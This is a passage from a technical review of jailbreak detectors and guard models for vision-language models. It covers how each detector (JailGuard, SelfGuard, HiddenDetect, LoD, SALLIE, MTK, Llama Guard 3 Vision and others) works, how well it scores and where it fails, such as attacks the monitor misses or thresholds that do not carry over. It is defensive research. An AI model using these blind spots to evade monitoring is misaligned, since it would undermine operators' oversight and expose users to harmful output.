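6. Compare every two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

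$$D_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} Q_i(k)\,\ln\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)},$$

which is zero when they are identical.

JailGuard flags the input if any $D_{ij}$ reaches a threshold (0.025 for images). Eight refusals would look stable, so a separate rule flags the input when every answer contains a refusal phrase.

Suppose there are only three copies and two of the answers are identical. If the third has a similarity of 0.5 to the others, the first row is (1, 1, 0.5), which becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The third row, (0.5, 0.5, 1), becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The divergence between them is about 0.19, well over the threshold. If the third answer had a similarity of 0.9, the divergence would be only 0.005. Because the rule uses the largest divergence, one deviating answer is enough to flag an input.

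The image test used 400 attacks and 600 benign inputs. JailGuard classified 82.9 percent of the inputs correctly and caught 88 percent of the attacks. Its precision of 74 percent implies an FPR of about 21 percent. The test favours the detector because all the attacks had already succeeded against the protected model, MiniGPT-4, and because the authors chose the threshold and the mix of alterations on 70 percent of the data, then reported results on all of it.

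The main practical objection is that the check takes a lot of computation and time. The default setting needs eight model calls before the user sees anything, and an input that passes needs a ninth to produce its answer. Zhang and colleagues report that the check uses 3,600 to 4,000 tokens per input. A provider can run the copies as one batch to shorten the wait, but this increased memory use on MiniGPT-4 by about 25 percent. Xu and colleagues found that processing took eight to nine times as long as normal on five models. On LLaVA-1.5, it rose from 6.4 to 53 seconds.

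Making more altered copies of an input catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. On a sample of 200 images, the detector caught 60 percent of attacks with two copies and 100 percent with 32. For most types of alteration, accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies and then fell, because each extra copy gives a benign input another chance to produce an odd answer.

JailGuard also works less well on the models that most need protection. When Xu and colleagues tested it against attacks using optimised noise, it caught 94 percent with GPT-4V as the protected model but only 32 percent with InstructBLIP, an open model with weaker safety training. JailGuard looks for differences between a model's answers to eight copies of an input, so it misses the attack if the model complies with all of them and the answers are similar.

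Open-ended requests also produce the instability the detector looks for. One of the paper's examples is a request to suggest names for a group chat, which produces a different list every time. Differences in wording alone can also trigger the detector. When the authors asked which pole Antarctica is at, a few answers made the same point in very different words, and the divergence reached 0.11, more than five times the threshold for text. Altering an image may change the correct answer. Rotating a picture can reverse left and right, and blurring a receipt can make the total unreadable.

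### JailDAM and SelfGuard: departure from normal use

A detector can also learn what ordinary inputs look like and flag inputs that differ from them. It doesn't need a collection of known attacks, which would soon go out of date. *JailDAM* (2025) describes such a detector. It trains on benign inputs and compares each new input with a memory of unsafe concepts. The concepts come from written safety policies, and the detector updates its memory during use.

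*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adopts the memory and adds two more scores. All three scores use CLIP embeddings. The detector trains on 239 benign image–question pairs and on versions of them altered to produce three kinds of synthetic deviation, without any real jailbreaks.

SelfGuard trains a small classifier to tell original image-question pairs from mismatched ones, and uses the classifier's estimated probability of a mismatch as the score. Half of the mismatched training pairs combine an image with another image's question. For the rest, SelfGuard replaces the things named in the question with others or blacks out half of the image. Unlike CIDER, SelfGuard directly tests whether the image and the question belong together.

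**Unsafe meaning.** The memory $P$ covers 13 categories of unsafe concept, with up to 40 descriptions of each. SelfGuard compares the image embedding and the text embedding with the memory separately. For an embedding $f$ of length $d$, it computes

$$z = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{f P^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where softmax turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1. With 13 entries, an input equally close to all of them would give each a weight of about 0.077, while an input about weapons should put much more weight on one or two. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, learns to reproduce the weights of benign inputs as $\hat z$. The score is the rebuilding error $\lVert \hat z - z \rVert^2$, added up over image and text, and it should be large for patterns unlike those in training.

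Because the weights add up to 1, they show which unsafe concepts an input is closest to but not whether it is close to any of them. The weights for a picture of a kitchen, for example, would still add up to 1 across the 13 unsafe categories. The score also depends on how many of these categories the memory covers. With one category in the memory, this score alone had an AUROC of 0.736 on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 0.914 with all 13.

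**Manipulated format.** SelfGuard makes harmless variants of each benign pair by cropping the image or rephrasing the question. It makes manipulated variants by adding a role-play instruction to the question and a distracting phrase to the image. If $s^+$ is the input's similarity to a harmless variant and $s^-$ its similarity to a manipulated one, the score is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + e^{s^-}},$$

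which rises as the input comes to resemble the manipulated variant more. The paper doesn't explain which variants it uses when a new input arrives, so anyone reimplementing the method will need to check the code.

The final score is a weighted sum of the three scores. SelfGuard learns the weights during training to balance the three tasks, then reuses them to combine the scores, but weights that help training may not be the best ones for detection. The training objective as printed would also reach a lower total loss by shrinking every weight to zero, so the actual code presumably prevents this. An operator with a validation set could fit the three weights directly.

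### How the detectors compared

Jing and colleagues tested their detector on MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K, with 218 MM-Vet pairs as the benign inputs. The table shows the AUROC of each detector described above that they included in the test.

| Detector | Overall | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 0.975 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.977 |
| JailDAM | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
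| JailGuard | 0.477 | 0.471 | 0.518 | 0.803 |

SelfGuard also takes 0.058 seconds per input on a single graphics card, and JailDAM is slightly faster. On this evidence, comparing an input with learned patterns is faster and more accurate than querying the model eight times.

JailGuard's overall score of 0.477 is slightly worse than guessing, yet its own paper reports 82.9 percent accuracy. The choice of inputs probably explains much of the difference. JailGuard's original evaluation included only attacks that had succeeded, whereas MM-SafetyBench includes many questions that a VLM will answer without any attack, so altering copies of those inputs leaves the responses largely unchanged. Some MM-Vet questions also depend on small details, so blurring or rotating the image may change the answer even when the input is benign. JailGuard did much better on JailBreakV-28K, where most items rely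 on elaborate wording that a small change can disrupt.

SelfGuard's overall AUROC of 0.975 is lower than its AUROC on each of the three attack sets. That can't be right if all four columns used the same scores and the same benign pairs, because the overall figure would then be an average of the other three, weighted by the number of attacks in each set. The difference is only about 0.002 and doesn't affect the ranking, but it suggests that the columns come from separate runs or samples. SelfGuard's lead of 0.02 over JailDAM was also measured with only 218 benign pairs, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

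A larger concern is that SelfGuard learned what normal inputs look like from MM-Vet, which also supplied the benign test inputs. Its 239 training pairs come from questions added in the second version of MM-Vet, and the 218 test pairs come from the first. The two groups don't overlap, but they share a style that the attack sets lack, so the detector could score well partly by recognising MM-Vet. Training on a different benign benchmark lowered the AUROC to 0.94 for separating JailBreakV-28K attacks from the same MM-Vet test pairs, which suggests that familiarity with MM-Vet helps but isn't the main reason for the result. SelfGuard also did well in a control where harmful and benign requests both appeared as rendered text.

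### What combining the scores adds

The authors also trained versions of SelfGuard with only one or two of the scores, and measured the AUROC of each.

| Scores used | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 0.875 | 0.905 | 0.916 |
| Unsafe meaning | 0.914 | 0.846 | 0.782 |
| Manipulated format | 0.854 | 0.791 | 0.825 |
| Mismatch and unsafe meaning | 0.945 | 0.921 | 0.940 |
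| Mismatch and format | 0.909 | 0.933 | 0.920 |
| Unsafe meaning and format | 0.928 | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| All three | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.977 |

On MM-SafetyBench, the mismatch score alone ranks a benign input above an attack in 12.5 percent of pairs. The unsafe-meaning score does better, at 8.6 percent, and combining all three scores lowers the rate from 8.6 to 2.3 percent. On JailBreakV-28K, however, unsafe meaning is the weakest of the three. An operator who doesn't know which attacks to expect therefore has good reason to use several scores, even if one looks sufficient on a particular test set.

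The ablation doesn't show that JailDAM would gain as much from the same additions. On MM-SafetyBench, JailDAM's AUROC of 0.947 is about equal to that of SelfGuard's best pair of scores and well above the 0.914 that SelfGuard's memory score reaches alone. On JailBreakV-28K, the gap between JailDAM and SelfGuard's memory score is wider, at 0.947 against 0.782. Part of the gain in the table thus comes from making up for a memory score weaker than JailDAM's. Nobody has reported results for JailDAM with the mismatch and format scores added.

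Combining helps most when ordinary inputs show one signal at a time and attacks show several. Each signal has plenty of innocent sources:

- **Mismatch:** a user uploads a holiday photograph and asks for a packing list, or leaves an old image in the conversation and changes the subject.
- **Unsafe meaning:** a parent photographs a bottle of bleach and asks what to do if a child drinks it, or a student asks about a picture of a battlefield.
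- **Manipulated format:** a teacher asks the model to play a historical figure, or a company's software wraps every question in the same long template.

Jing and colleagues built benign test inputs of all three kinds, and safety-sensitive wording caused the most false alarms. This fits how the memory works, since the weight for the bleach question falls on a few unsafe concepts, as it would for a harmful request. The score does not reflect the parent's intent to prevent harm.

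A weighted sum can't fully solve this, because one very high score can push an innocent input over the threshold. It can also miss an attack that raises only one score slightly, such as a fluent request that suits its picture and avoids obviously unsafe terms. Operators should therefore log each of the three scores as well as the total. If one score causes most false alarms on their own traffic, they can lower its weight or send those inputs to a second check.

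## Detecting attacks from the model's internal activity

A detector with access to a VLM's hidden states does not need a separate encoder, because it can use what the model has already computed about an input. These detectors assume that a VLM's middle layers may process a disguised request much as they process requests the model refuses, even though the model goes on to answer it. If so, a detector can find signs of the harmful request before the model produces any text.

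### Traces of the request in the middle layers

Most of these detectors use the hidden state at the last token of the input. Each position can draw only on the positions before it, so only the last can draw on the whole image and question. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compared using the last token with averaging over all positions. The last token worked better in three of the four combinations of model and input type tested, and averaging flagged more than 80 percent of benign text inputs on both models.

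In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the hidden states at each layer pointed towards words associated with refusal. The gap between unsafe and safe inputs grew through the middle layers and then shrank towards the end. They attribute this to the middle layers picking up the unsafe content and the later ones diluting it while preparing a relevant answer. The signal was weaker and peaked later for jailbreaks than for direct requests, and it peaked later still when a generated image came with the text. They also report that attacks with later peaks succeed more often, but the evidence is a plot of four kinds of query, with no correlation coefficient.

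In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, a revised version of the Learning to Detect (LoD) paper, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) support the premise with a different measurement. They trained a classifier at each layer to separate safe inputs from openly harmful ones, then applied the classifiers to jailbreaks. On average, the estimated probability that an input was unsafe was higher for jailbreaks than for safe inputs but lower than for openly harmful ones, so the disguise weakened the signal without removing it.

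The two papers disagree about the effect of images. Jiang and colleagues find that images delay the signal, while Liang and colleagues' classifiers passed 90 percent accuracy by the fourth layer, compared with about the tenth in text-only models. Both findings could hold, because a hidden state can differ between safe and harmful inputs long before it points towards a refusal. However, the safe inputs came from a set of questions about photographs and the harmful ones from a list of instructions, so the classifiers may have reached high accuracy early by distinguishing questions from instructions.

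The most useful layers vary by model and input type, and they are not always in the middle. Azov and colleagues chose layers by their performance on validation data. For Gemma 3, they selected the first half of the layers for text and the second half for images. For SmolVLM2, a smaller open model, they selected the second half for both. An operator therefore can't assume that a layer range that works for one model will work for another.

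### Measuring hidden states along one direction

HiddenDetect turns the refusal signal into a score using a list of refusal-related words. To compile the list, Jiang and colleagues collected a VLM's refusals of harmful image–text prompts and picked out the most frequent refusal words. They then converted the hidden states for such prompts into scores over the model's vocabulary and added any new refusal-related words that were among the five highest-scoring at each layer. They repeated this until few new words appeared.

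For a new input, the detector works as follows:

1. Take the hidden state of the last token at layer $l$ and convert it into a vector of vocabulary scores, $h_l$, using the matrix with which the model normally chooses its next word.
2. Compute the cosine similarity $F_l$ between $h_l$ and a refusal vector, which has a 1 for each word on the list and a 0 for every other word.
3. Combine the values of $F_l$ over a chosen range of layers by computing the area under their curve, and flag the input if the result exceeds a threshold.

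Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "sorry", "illegal" and "cake", and the first two are on the list. Vocabulary scores of 2, 2 and 1 give $F_l = 4/(3\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.94. Scores of 1, 1 and 7 give about 0.20.

To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues ran six safe and six unsafe examples through the model and computed the average gap in $F_l$ between the two groups. They then selected the range from the first to the last layer at which the gap is larger than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6, this gave layers 16 to 29. The choice made a large difference on FigStep's typographic attacks, where AUROC was 0.83 with the chosen layers, 0.64 with all layers and 0.50 with the chosen layers left out.

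Jiang and colleagues also tested whether these layers affect refusals. They scaled up the layers' weights by 10 or 20 percent and gave the model benign questions that contained alarming words. Refusals rose from 33 to 47 and 49. This suggests the layers contribute to refusal, but without the same test on layers outside the range, it doesn't show that they affect refusal more than other layers do.

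HiddenDetect's average AUROC over two text and two image test sets was 0.92 on LLaVA-1.6, 0.90 on CogVLM and 0.83 on Qwen-VL. On LLaVA-1.6, it reached 0.976 for FigStep requests given as text but only 0.846 for those given as images. This gap is consistent with images weakening the signal, although the benign inputs in the two tests also differed.

The method is training-free, as Jiang and colleagues say, in the sense that it fits no parameters, but it uses six unsafe examples to choose the layers. Two of these have the layout of MM-SafetyBench images and one has that of FigStep, and both benchmarks also appear in the test. The word list also measures more than refusal. Its 20 entries include "sorry" and "unfortunately" but also "criminal", "deadly" and "conspiracy", so a harmless question about a murder trial could raise the score because of its subject alone.

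A detector can instead learn its direction from attacks. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, built a detector called NEARSIDE for optimised pixel noise. It uses pairs of inputs that are identical except that one image has the noise and the other doesn't. If $E^i_{\text{adv}}$ and $E^i_{\text{b}}$ are the last-layer hidden states for the attacked and benign inputs in pair $i$, the "attacking direction" is their average difference over $n$ pairs:

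$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(E^i_{\text{adv}} - E^i_{\text{b}}\right).$$

A new input's score is the projection of its hidden state $E$ onto this direction, $E \cdot D / \lVert D \rVert$. The threshold is the average projection over all training inputs. If benign training inputs average 2 and attacked ones average 6, the detector flags anything above 4.

Huang and colleagues trained NEARSIDE on 500 pairs per VLM and tested it on three further sets of 500. Average accuracy was 83.1 percent on LLaVA and 93.5 percent on MiniGPT-4, where guessing would score 50. Recall was lowest on one LLaVA test set, where the threshold didn't carry over to the new data and NEARSIDE caught only 43 percent of attacks, with an FPR of about 1 percent. Lowering the threshold raised recall to 87.6 percent, and the reported scores imply that the FPR rose to about 7 percent. The direction still separated most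 of the inputs, but Huang and colleagues found the better threshold by looking at the test data.

It is less clear what the direction represents. Huang and colleagues interpret it as the model's shift from harmless to harmful behaviour. But the inputs in each pair differ only in the noise, so the direction could encode the presence of noise instead. Failed attacks, which contain noise but produce no harmful answer, would help distinguish these explanations, but the dataset includes only pairs in which the attack succeeded. If the direction encodes only noise, NEARSIDE would have nothing to measure in typographic attacks, which the paper doesn't test.

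### Gradients towards a compliant answer

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), developed for text-only models, compares gradients instead of hidden states. The detector pairs the user's prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes how each model parameter would have to change to make that reply more likely. The idea is that a model trained to refuse would need similar changes for most unsafe prompts and different ones for safe prompts.

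GradSafe needs only two unsafe and two safe reference prompts. It cuts the gradient matrices into rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each slice, it averages the gradients of the two unsafe prompts and measures the cosine similarity between each of the four prompts' gradients and that average. It keeps the roughly 200,000 slices where the unsafe prompts' average similarity is more than 1 higher than the safe prompts'. A new prompt's score is the average similarity between its gradients and the unsafe average over these slices.

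Because cosine similarity can't exceed 1, a gap above 1 means the safe prompts' gradients point away from the unsafe reference. The unsafe prompts' similarity is inflated because the reference is the average of their own gradients. Even two gradients of equal length at right angles to each other would each have a similarity of 0.71 to their average. The selection therefore depends heavily on the two safe prompts, and an operator should check that other safe prompts give similar results.

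On XSTest, a text benchmark in which many safe prompts resemble harmful ones, GradSafe caught 95 percent of the unsafe prompts. Its precision of 86 percent implies that it flagged about 13 percent of the safe ones. The method also works on VLMs, though it did less well than HiddenDetect in Jiang and colleagues' tests, where GradSafe's average AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.80. Liang and colleagues found that GradSafe's performance varied widely between attacks.

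### Learning the usual pattern across layers

HiddenDetect adds up its layer scores, so two inputs with very different patterns can have the same total. LoD keeps the layers separate and learns which patterns are normal. It trains only on safe inputs and openly harmful ones, without any jailbreaks.

The first part of LoD is a linear classifier at each layer. It converts the hidden state $e^l$ at layer $l$ into an estimated probability that the input is unsafe:

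$$C_l(e^l) = \text{sigmoid}(w^{\top} e^l + b).$$

Each layer has its own learned vector $w$ and number $b$, and the sigmoid function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues used 100 safe and 100 harmful inputs for training, and another 100 of each for validation. Both the safe and the harmful inputs used generated images. LoD keeps only the layers whose classifier is at least 90 percent accurate on the validation inputs, and collects the probabilities from those classifiers in a vector $S$.

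The second part is an autoencoder trained on the vectors of 320 safe inputs. Like SelfGuard's score for unsafe meaning, LoD's score is the rebuilding error. If $\hat S$ is the rebuilt version of $S$, the error is

$$\delta = \lVert \hat S - S \rVert_2^2,$$

and LoD flags the input if $\delta$ exceeds a threshold.

In an invented three-layer example, safe inputs usually have probabilities of about (0.1, 0.2, 0.1). An attack with (0.1, 0.7, 0.4) looks safe at the first layer but not at the others. If the autoencoder rebuilds it as the familiar (0.1, 0.2, 0.1), then $\delta = 0 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34$.

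LoD's average AUROC over six kinds of attack, none used in training, was between 0.97 and 0.98 on each of three VLMs. Its classifiers and its autoencoder both contribute to this result. When Liang and colleagues replaced the classifiers' probabilities with HiddenDetect's layer scores, average AUROC fell to as low as 0.81. When they replaced the autoencoder with a rule that flags an input if any layer exceeds its own threshold, the average fell to between 0.86 and 0.88.

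However, the any-layer rule is a weak baseline. Each layer's threshold lets 95 percent of safe inputs pass, but an input has to pass at every layer. With 30 independent layers, about 79 percent of safe inputs would fail at least one. Real layers are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but a safe input still has many chances to trigger an alarm. Averaging the layer probabilities would be a fairer comparison, but the ablation doesn't include it.

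An autoencoder trained on safe inputs responds to anything unfamiliar, harmful or not. In one example from the paper, a harmless request for code to reproduce a figure scored higher than an attack that hid its request in a word puzzle. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the unusual complexity of the harmless request. They also showed the autoencoder openly harmful inputs during training to teach it to rebuild them badly. Average AUROC rose slightly on two models and fell from 0.984 to 0.973 on the third, so operators have little reason to add harmful inputs to the training data.

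### Comparing an input with labelled neighbours

Another approach stores the hidden states of many labelled examples and checks which of them a new input most resembles. It can handle several unrelated clusters of attacks because it doesn't assume that a single direction or linear boundary separates attacks from benign inputs.

Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), from 2025, is one such detector. As Azov and colleagues describe it, RCS first learns a projection of the hidden states that brings out safety-related differences, then compares an input's distance from benign examples with its distance from malicious ones at individually selected layers. One variant uses the nearest examples, and the other uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a group of examples spreads in each direction.

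SALLIE simplifies this design. It skips the learned projection, counts neighbours instead of comparing distances, and averages over a continuous range of layers. At layer $l$, it finds the $k$ stored examples whose hidden states have the highest cosine similarity to the input's. The layer's score is the share of them that are malicious,

$$p^{(l)}(x) = \frac{\text{number of malicious neighbours at layer } l}{k},$$

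and the final score is the average over the chosen layers $\mathcal{L}$,

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} p^{(l)}(x).$$

Suppose SALLIE uses 10 neighbours in each of three layers, and 7, 9 and 8 of them are malicious, respectively. The layer scores are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.8. With a threshold of 0.65, SALLIE would flag the input.

An input's score depends partly on the ratio of benign to malicious examples in the reference set. SALLIE's set has about 45,000 benign examples and 20,000 malicious ones, so neighbours drawn at random would give an average score of about 0.31. Adding more malicious examples would tend to raise every input's score, so an operator who updates the set also has to reset the threshold.

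Counting neighbours also ignores how close they are. An input unlike anything in the reference set still has $k$ nearest neighbours, and SALLIE counts them the same way it would count near-duplicates. A medical scan might score high only because the nearest examples, though distant, happen to be malicious. RCS keeps the distances, but it requires training a projection for each layer, and Azov and colleagues found that its results varied with the random seed used in training. In their matched comparison on three models, neither detector was better on every measure.

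SALLIE's malicious examples include both jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in content the model reads, such as a web page). The detector puts both in one class, so an operator can't tell from a flag which type of attack it found.

### Tracking neighbours from layer to layer

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) also compares an input with stored examples, but it tracks how the comparison changes across the model's layers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) plots these changes for one kind of text jailbreak. In the early layers, the jailbreaks and other prompts were close together. Around layers 16 to 20, the jailbreaks were nearer to harmful prompts, and after about layer 22 they moved closer to benign ones. A benign prompt tends to stay near other benign prompts throughout.

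MTK turns this movement into a score in four steps:

1. At each layer, rank all the stored examples by their distance from the input, with the nearest first.
2. Find the 10 nearest benign examples and average their ranks.
3. List these averages in order of layer, which gives one number per layer.
4. Pass the list to an isolation forest, and flag the input if the forest rates it as more unusual than nearly all benign inputs.

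An isolation forest is a set of decision trees that split the data at random. An unusual point takes fewer splits to separate from the rest, so it gets a higher anomaly score. MTK trains the forest only on the lists of benign inputs.

If the 10 nearest examples at some layer are all benign, their ranks are 1 to 10, which average 5.5, the lowest possible value. If the 20 nearest examples are harmful and the next 10 are benign, the benign examples hold ranks 21 to 30, which average 25.5. In a hypothetical case, a benign input might produce averages of 5.5, 6 and 5.5 across three layers, and an attack might produce 7, 25.5 and 6. The two are nearly the same at the final layer, so a detector that measured only that layer would probably miss the attack.

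Ranks are useful because they don't depend on the scale of the hidden states, which can differ greatly between layers. But they can't show whether the nearest benign example is close or merely closer than the others. The paper acknowledges that rank may not be the best measure of closeness.

For VLMs, Zhang and colleagues used 300 benign and 300 openly harmful image–text pairs as stored examples, none of which were jailbreaks. The benign test inputs came from MM-Vet. The table gives the AUROC of MTK and of HiddenDetect, which had the next-highest average on both models.

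| VLM and detector | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep images | JailBreakV-28K | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, MTK | 0.911 | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.940 |
| LLaVA-1.6, HiddenDetect | 0.968 | 0.877 | 0.938 | 0.928 |
| Qwen-VL, MTK | 0.818 | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.924 |
| Qwen-VL, HiddenDetect | 0.774 | 0.980 | 0.881 | 0.878 |

None of the five other detectors in the comparison, including CIDER, MirrorCheck, JailGuard and JailDAM, averaged above 0.83 on either model. MTK's lead over HiddenDetect is much smaller, and MTK scores lower than HiddenDetect on MM-SafetyBench with LLaVA-1.6.

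HiddenDetect's own paper reports quite different figures for Qwen-VL, with 0.910 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.764 on FigStep images. The two papers therefore differ on which attacks are harder to detect, although both used the same VLM and took their benign inputs from MM-Vet. The FigStep scores differ by 0.22, nearly five times MTK's average lead over HiddenDetect on that model. Something in the implementation, such as the choice of layers, evidently affects the scores more than the difference between the two designs does. JailDAM's results also conflict. Its AUROC on MM-SafetyBench is 0.612 or lower here, far below its score in Jing and colleagues' test.

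The paper also tested the detectors on benign image–text pairs that look harmful on the surface. MTK flagged 1.4 percent of them on LLaVA-1.6 and 7.3 percent on Qwen-VL, while HiddenDetect flagged 23.4 and 11.5 percent. HiddenDetect's word list probably explains some of its false alarms. But MTK had an advantage, because 50 of its 300 benign examples came from the same benchmark as these test inputs. In a separate test on text, adding such examples to other detectors' training data gave mixed results, so this advantage may not explain the whole difference. The MTK paper also reports that MTK withstood adaptive attackers better than HiddenDetect and GradSafe did.

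### Access, training data and running cost

These detectors all need access to the running model, but they differ in what else an operator must supply. The table shows how much data each one used in the published VLM tests, except for GradSafe, whose figures come from its text-only version.

| Detector | What it reads | Examples needed | Work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Hidden states from a range of layers | 6 safe and 6 unsafe inputs, plus harmful prompts for the word list | One forward pass |
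| NEARSIDE | Hidden state from the last layer | 500 pairs of clean and attacked images | One forward pass |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 2 safe and 2 unsafe prompts | One forward and one backward pass |
| LoD | Hidden states from most layers | 200 safe and 200 harmful inputs, plus 400 safe ones for the autoencoder | One forward pass |
| RCS | Hidden states from selected layers | Labelled benign and malicious inputs | One forward pass and a neighbour search |
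| SALLIE | Hidden states from a range of layers | About 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious inputs | One forward pass and a neighbour search |
| MTK | Hidden states from all layers | 300 benign and 300 harmful inputs | One forward pass and a neighbour search |

A forward pass runs the input through the model once, and a backward pass computes the gradients. NEARSIDE and SALLIE need examples of actual attacks, which an operator may not have for a new kind of attack. LoD and MTK need only openly harmful requests, which are easy to find in public datasets.

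Liang and colleagues timed several detectors on three VLMs. LoD took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds per input, HiddenDetect 0.39 to 0.86, GradSafe 0.85 to 1.08, and JailGuard 15 to 21. LoD and HiddenDetect both need a single forward pass, so the difference between them may reflect their code more than their designs. GradSafe's backward pass also takes a lot of memory, and on Qwen2.5-VL it needed four graphics cards while the other detectors needed one. Huang and colleagues measured 0.14 seconds for NEARSIDE on LLaVA, but on different hardware.

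For an operator who hosts the VLM, the added time can be much shorter than these times, because the model must run a forward pass over the input anyway before it produces the first token of an answer. A detector that reads hidden states can use that pass, add a small calculation, and stop the request before the model generates anything. With 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, LoD's classifiers have about 131,000 parameters in total, compared with billions in the VLM.

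Memory can still be a problem if the software saves more than the detector needs. At two bytes per number, the last token's hidden states from those 32 layers take up about a quarter of a megabyte. Saving them for every token of a 1,000-token input takes about 262 megabytes, and a busy server handles many inputs at once. The operator should therefore save only the last token's hidden states during the pass.

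Searching for neighbours adds computation. For 1,000 tokens of text, SALLIE took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds, including the forward pass through the language model. For images, where the selected settings used full-length hidden states, it took 0.5 to 2 seconds, not counting the image encoder. Storing 65,000 examples at 17 layers of Gemma 3 would take about 5.7 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Compressing each hidden state to 64 numbers would reduce this to about 140 megabytes. Azov and colleagues found that this compression cut the search time for images on Gemma 3 from about one second to less than 50 milliseconds, with nearly the same performance on validation data.

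Azov and colleagues suggest that customers who can't see a rented model's hidden states run an open model in front of it and read the open model's hidden states instead, but they haven't tested this. It would require an additional forward pass, and noise optimised for the rented model might leave little trace in the open one. NEARSIDE's direction transfers to some extent between VLMs. Huang and colleagues fitted a linear map on 5,000 benign inputs and reached an average accuracy of 85 percent from LLaVA to MiniGPT-4 and 69 percent from MiniGPT-4 to LLaVA. But the detector still has to read the second model's hidden states, so this doesn't help customers who can't see them.

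Hosting the model also lets the operator decide when it changes. A new version can have different hidden states, which would make the old directions, classifiers and stored examples unreliable. Refitting LoD takes about 14 seconds of training once the hidden states are available. For SALLIE, the operator would need to run the roughly 65,000 reference examples through the new model and check the threshold again before turning the detector back on.

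## Guard models that judge content, and what they add to the model's own refusals

A guard model is usually a VLM fine-tuned to judge a request or an answer. It doesn't need the hidden states of the VLM it protects, so an operator can use one with a rented model to check requests before they reach the model, answers before they reach the user, or both.

### From a written policy to a verdict

Meta's guard for images and text shows the usual design. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, build its input from four parts:

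1. Numbered descriptions of 13 unsafe categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and self-harm.
2. An instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's answer.
3. The conversation, including the image.
4. The required output format.

The guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories the content violates. For training, Chi and colleagues removed random categories that an example didn't violate and shuffled the numbering, so that the guard would learn to use the list it receives instead of memorising one.

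The verdict is a word, but an operator can also get a score from the probabilities that the guard assigns to the two possible words. The SingGuard Team at Ant Group (2026), in *SingGuard*, use this calculation to measure how confident their guard is. For the verdict "unsafe", it is

$$s = \frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{safe}) + p(\text{unsafe})}.$$

If the guard assigns a probability of 0.60 to "unsafe" and 0.15 to "safe", $s$ is 0.80, and the operator can set a threshold on it as with any other detector's score. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard that directly returns a continuous score when given a plain-language question about one safety concern.

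### Judging the request instead of its packaging

Most of the detectors described so far respond to the form of an attack, such as an image with uneven entropy or a string of gibberish. A guard model judges what the user is asking for, so it can catch an attack whose form looks ordinary. For example, a guard that recognises what an image shows could flag the natural-looking attack images on which Kao and colleagues' entropy detector performed near chance. A guard should also pass the cake recipe rendered as an image, which a detector of manipulative form would flag.

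A guard model only works if it interprets the input the same way as the model it protects. That is hard when the image and text are harmless separately but harmful together. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldVLM*, give the example of bringing chrysanthemums to a wedding, which is offensive in cultures that associate the flowers with mourning. They trained a guard to reason in three steps, using 4,238 image–text pairs, half of them safe. The guard examines the text and image separately, considers what could follow from the two together, and then decides whether the combination poses a risk under the policy.

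ShieldVLM correctly classified 91 percent of 420 test prompts, half of which were harmful only when their image and text were combined. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 52 percent and OpenAI's moderation tool scored 50 percent, the same score a guard would get by calling every prompt safe.

The 91 percent probably overstates ShieldVLM's ability to judge such combinations. The harmful test items came from the same dataset as the harmful training items, while the safe test items came from other collections. Removing the reasoning from training lowered average accuracy by less than 1 point on this kind of content, but by 5.5 points on openly harmful content from other datasets. Cui and colleagues suspect that the version trained without reasoning learned superficial patterns. If so, those patterns were enough for it to do well on the main test.

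### The main open guards and their training data

Some guards judge an image without an accompanying question. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained one that returns a rating, a category and a written rationale. Operators can edit its policy, for example to allow nudity in medical images. To teach the guard to follow such edits, the researchers took images they had rated unsafe, changed the policy to allow the violated category, and relabeled the images as safe.

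The larger LlavaGuard model reached a balanced accuracy of 91 percent on its own test set. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged fewer than 1 percent of the unsafe images in that test, but Meta built it for conversations, not for images alone. LlavaGuard, in turn, had an F1 of only 0.27 when the SingGuard Team tested it on MM-SafetyBench, where the harm often depends on the question and the image together.

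Guards released in 2026 combine these functions. SingGuard and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*) both judge text, images and answers against a policy the operator supplies at run time.

| Guard | Parameters | What it judges | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 11 billion | Image–text prompts and text answers | 22,500 labelled prompts and 40,034 labelled answers |
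| LlavaGuard | 0.5 or 7 billion | Images alone | 4,571 labelled examples |
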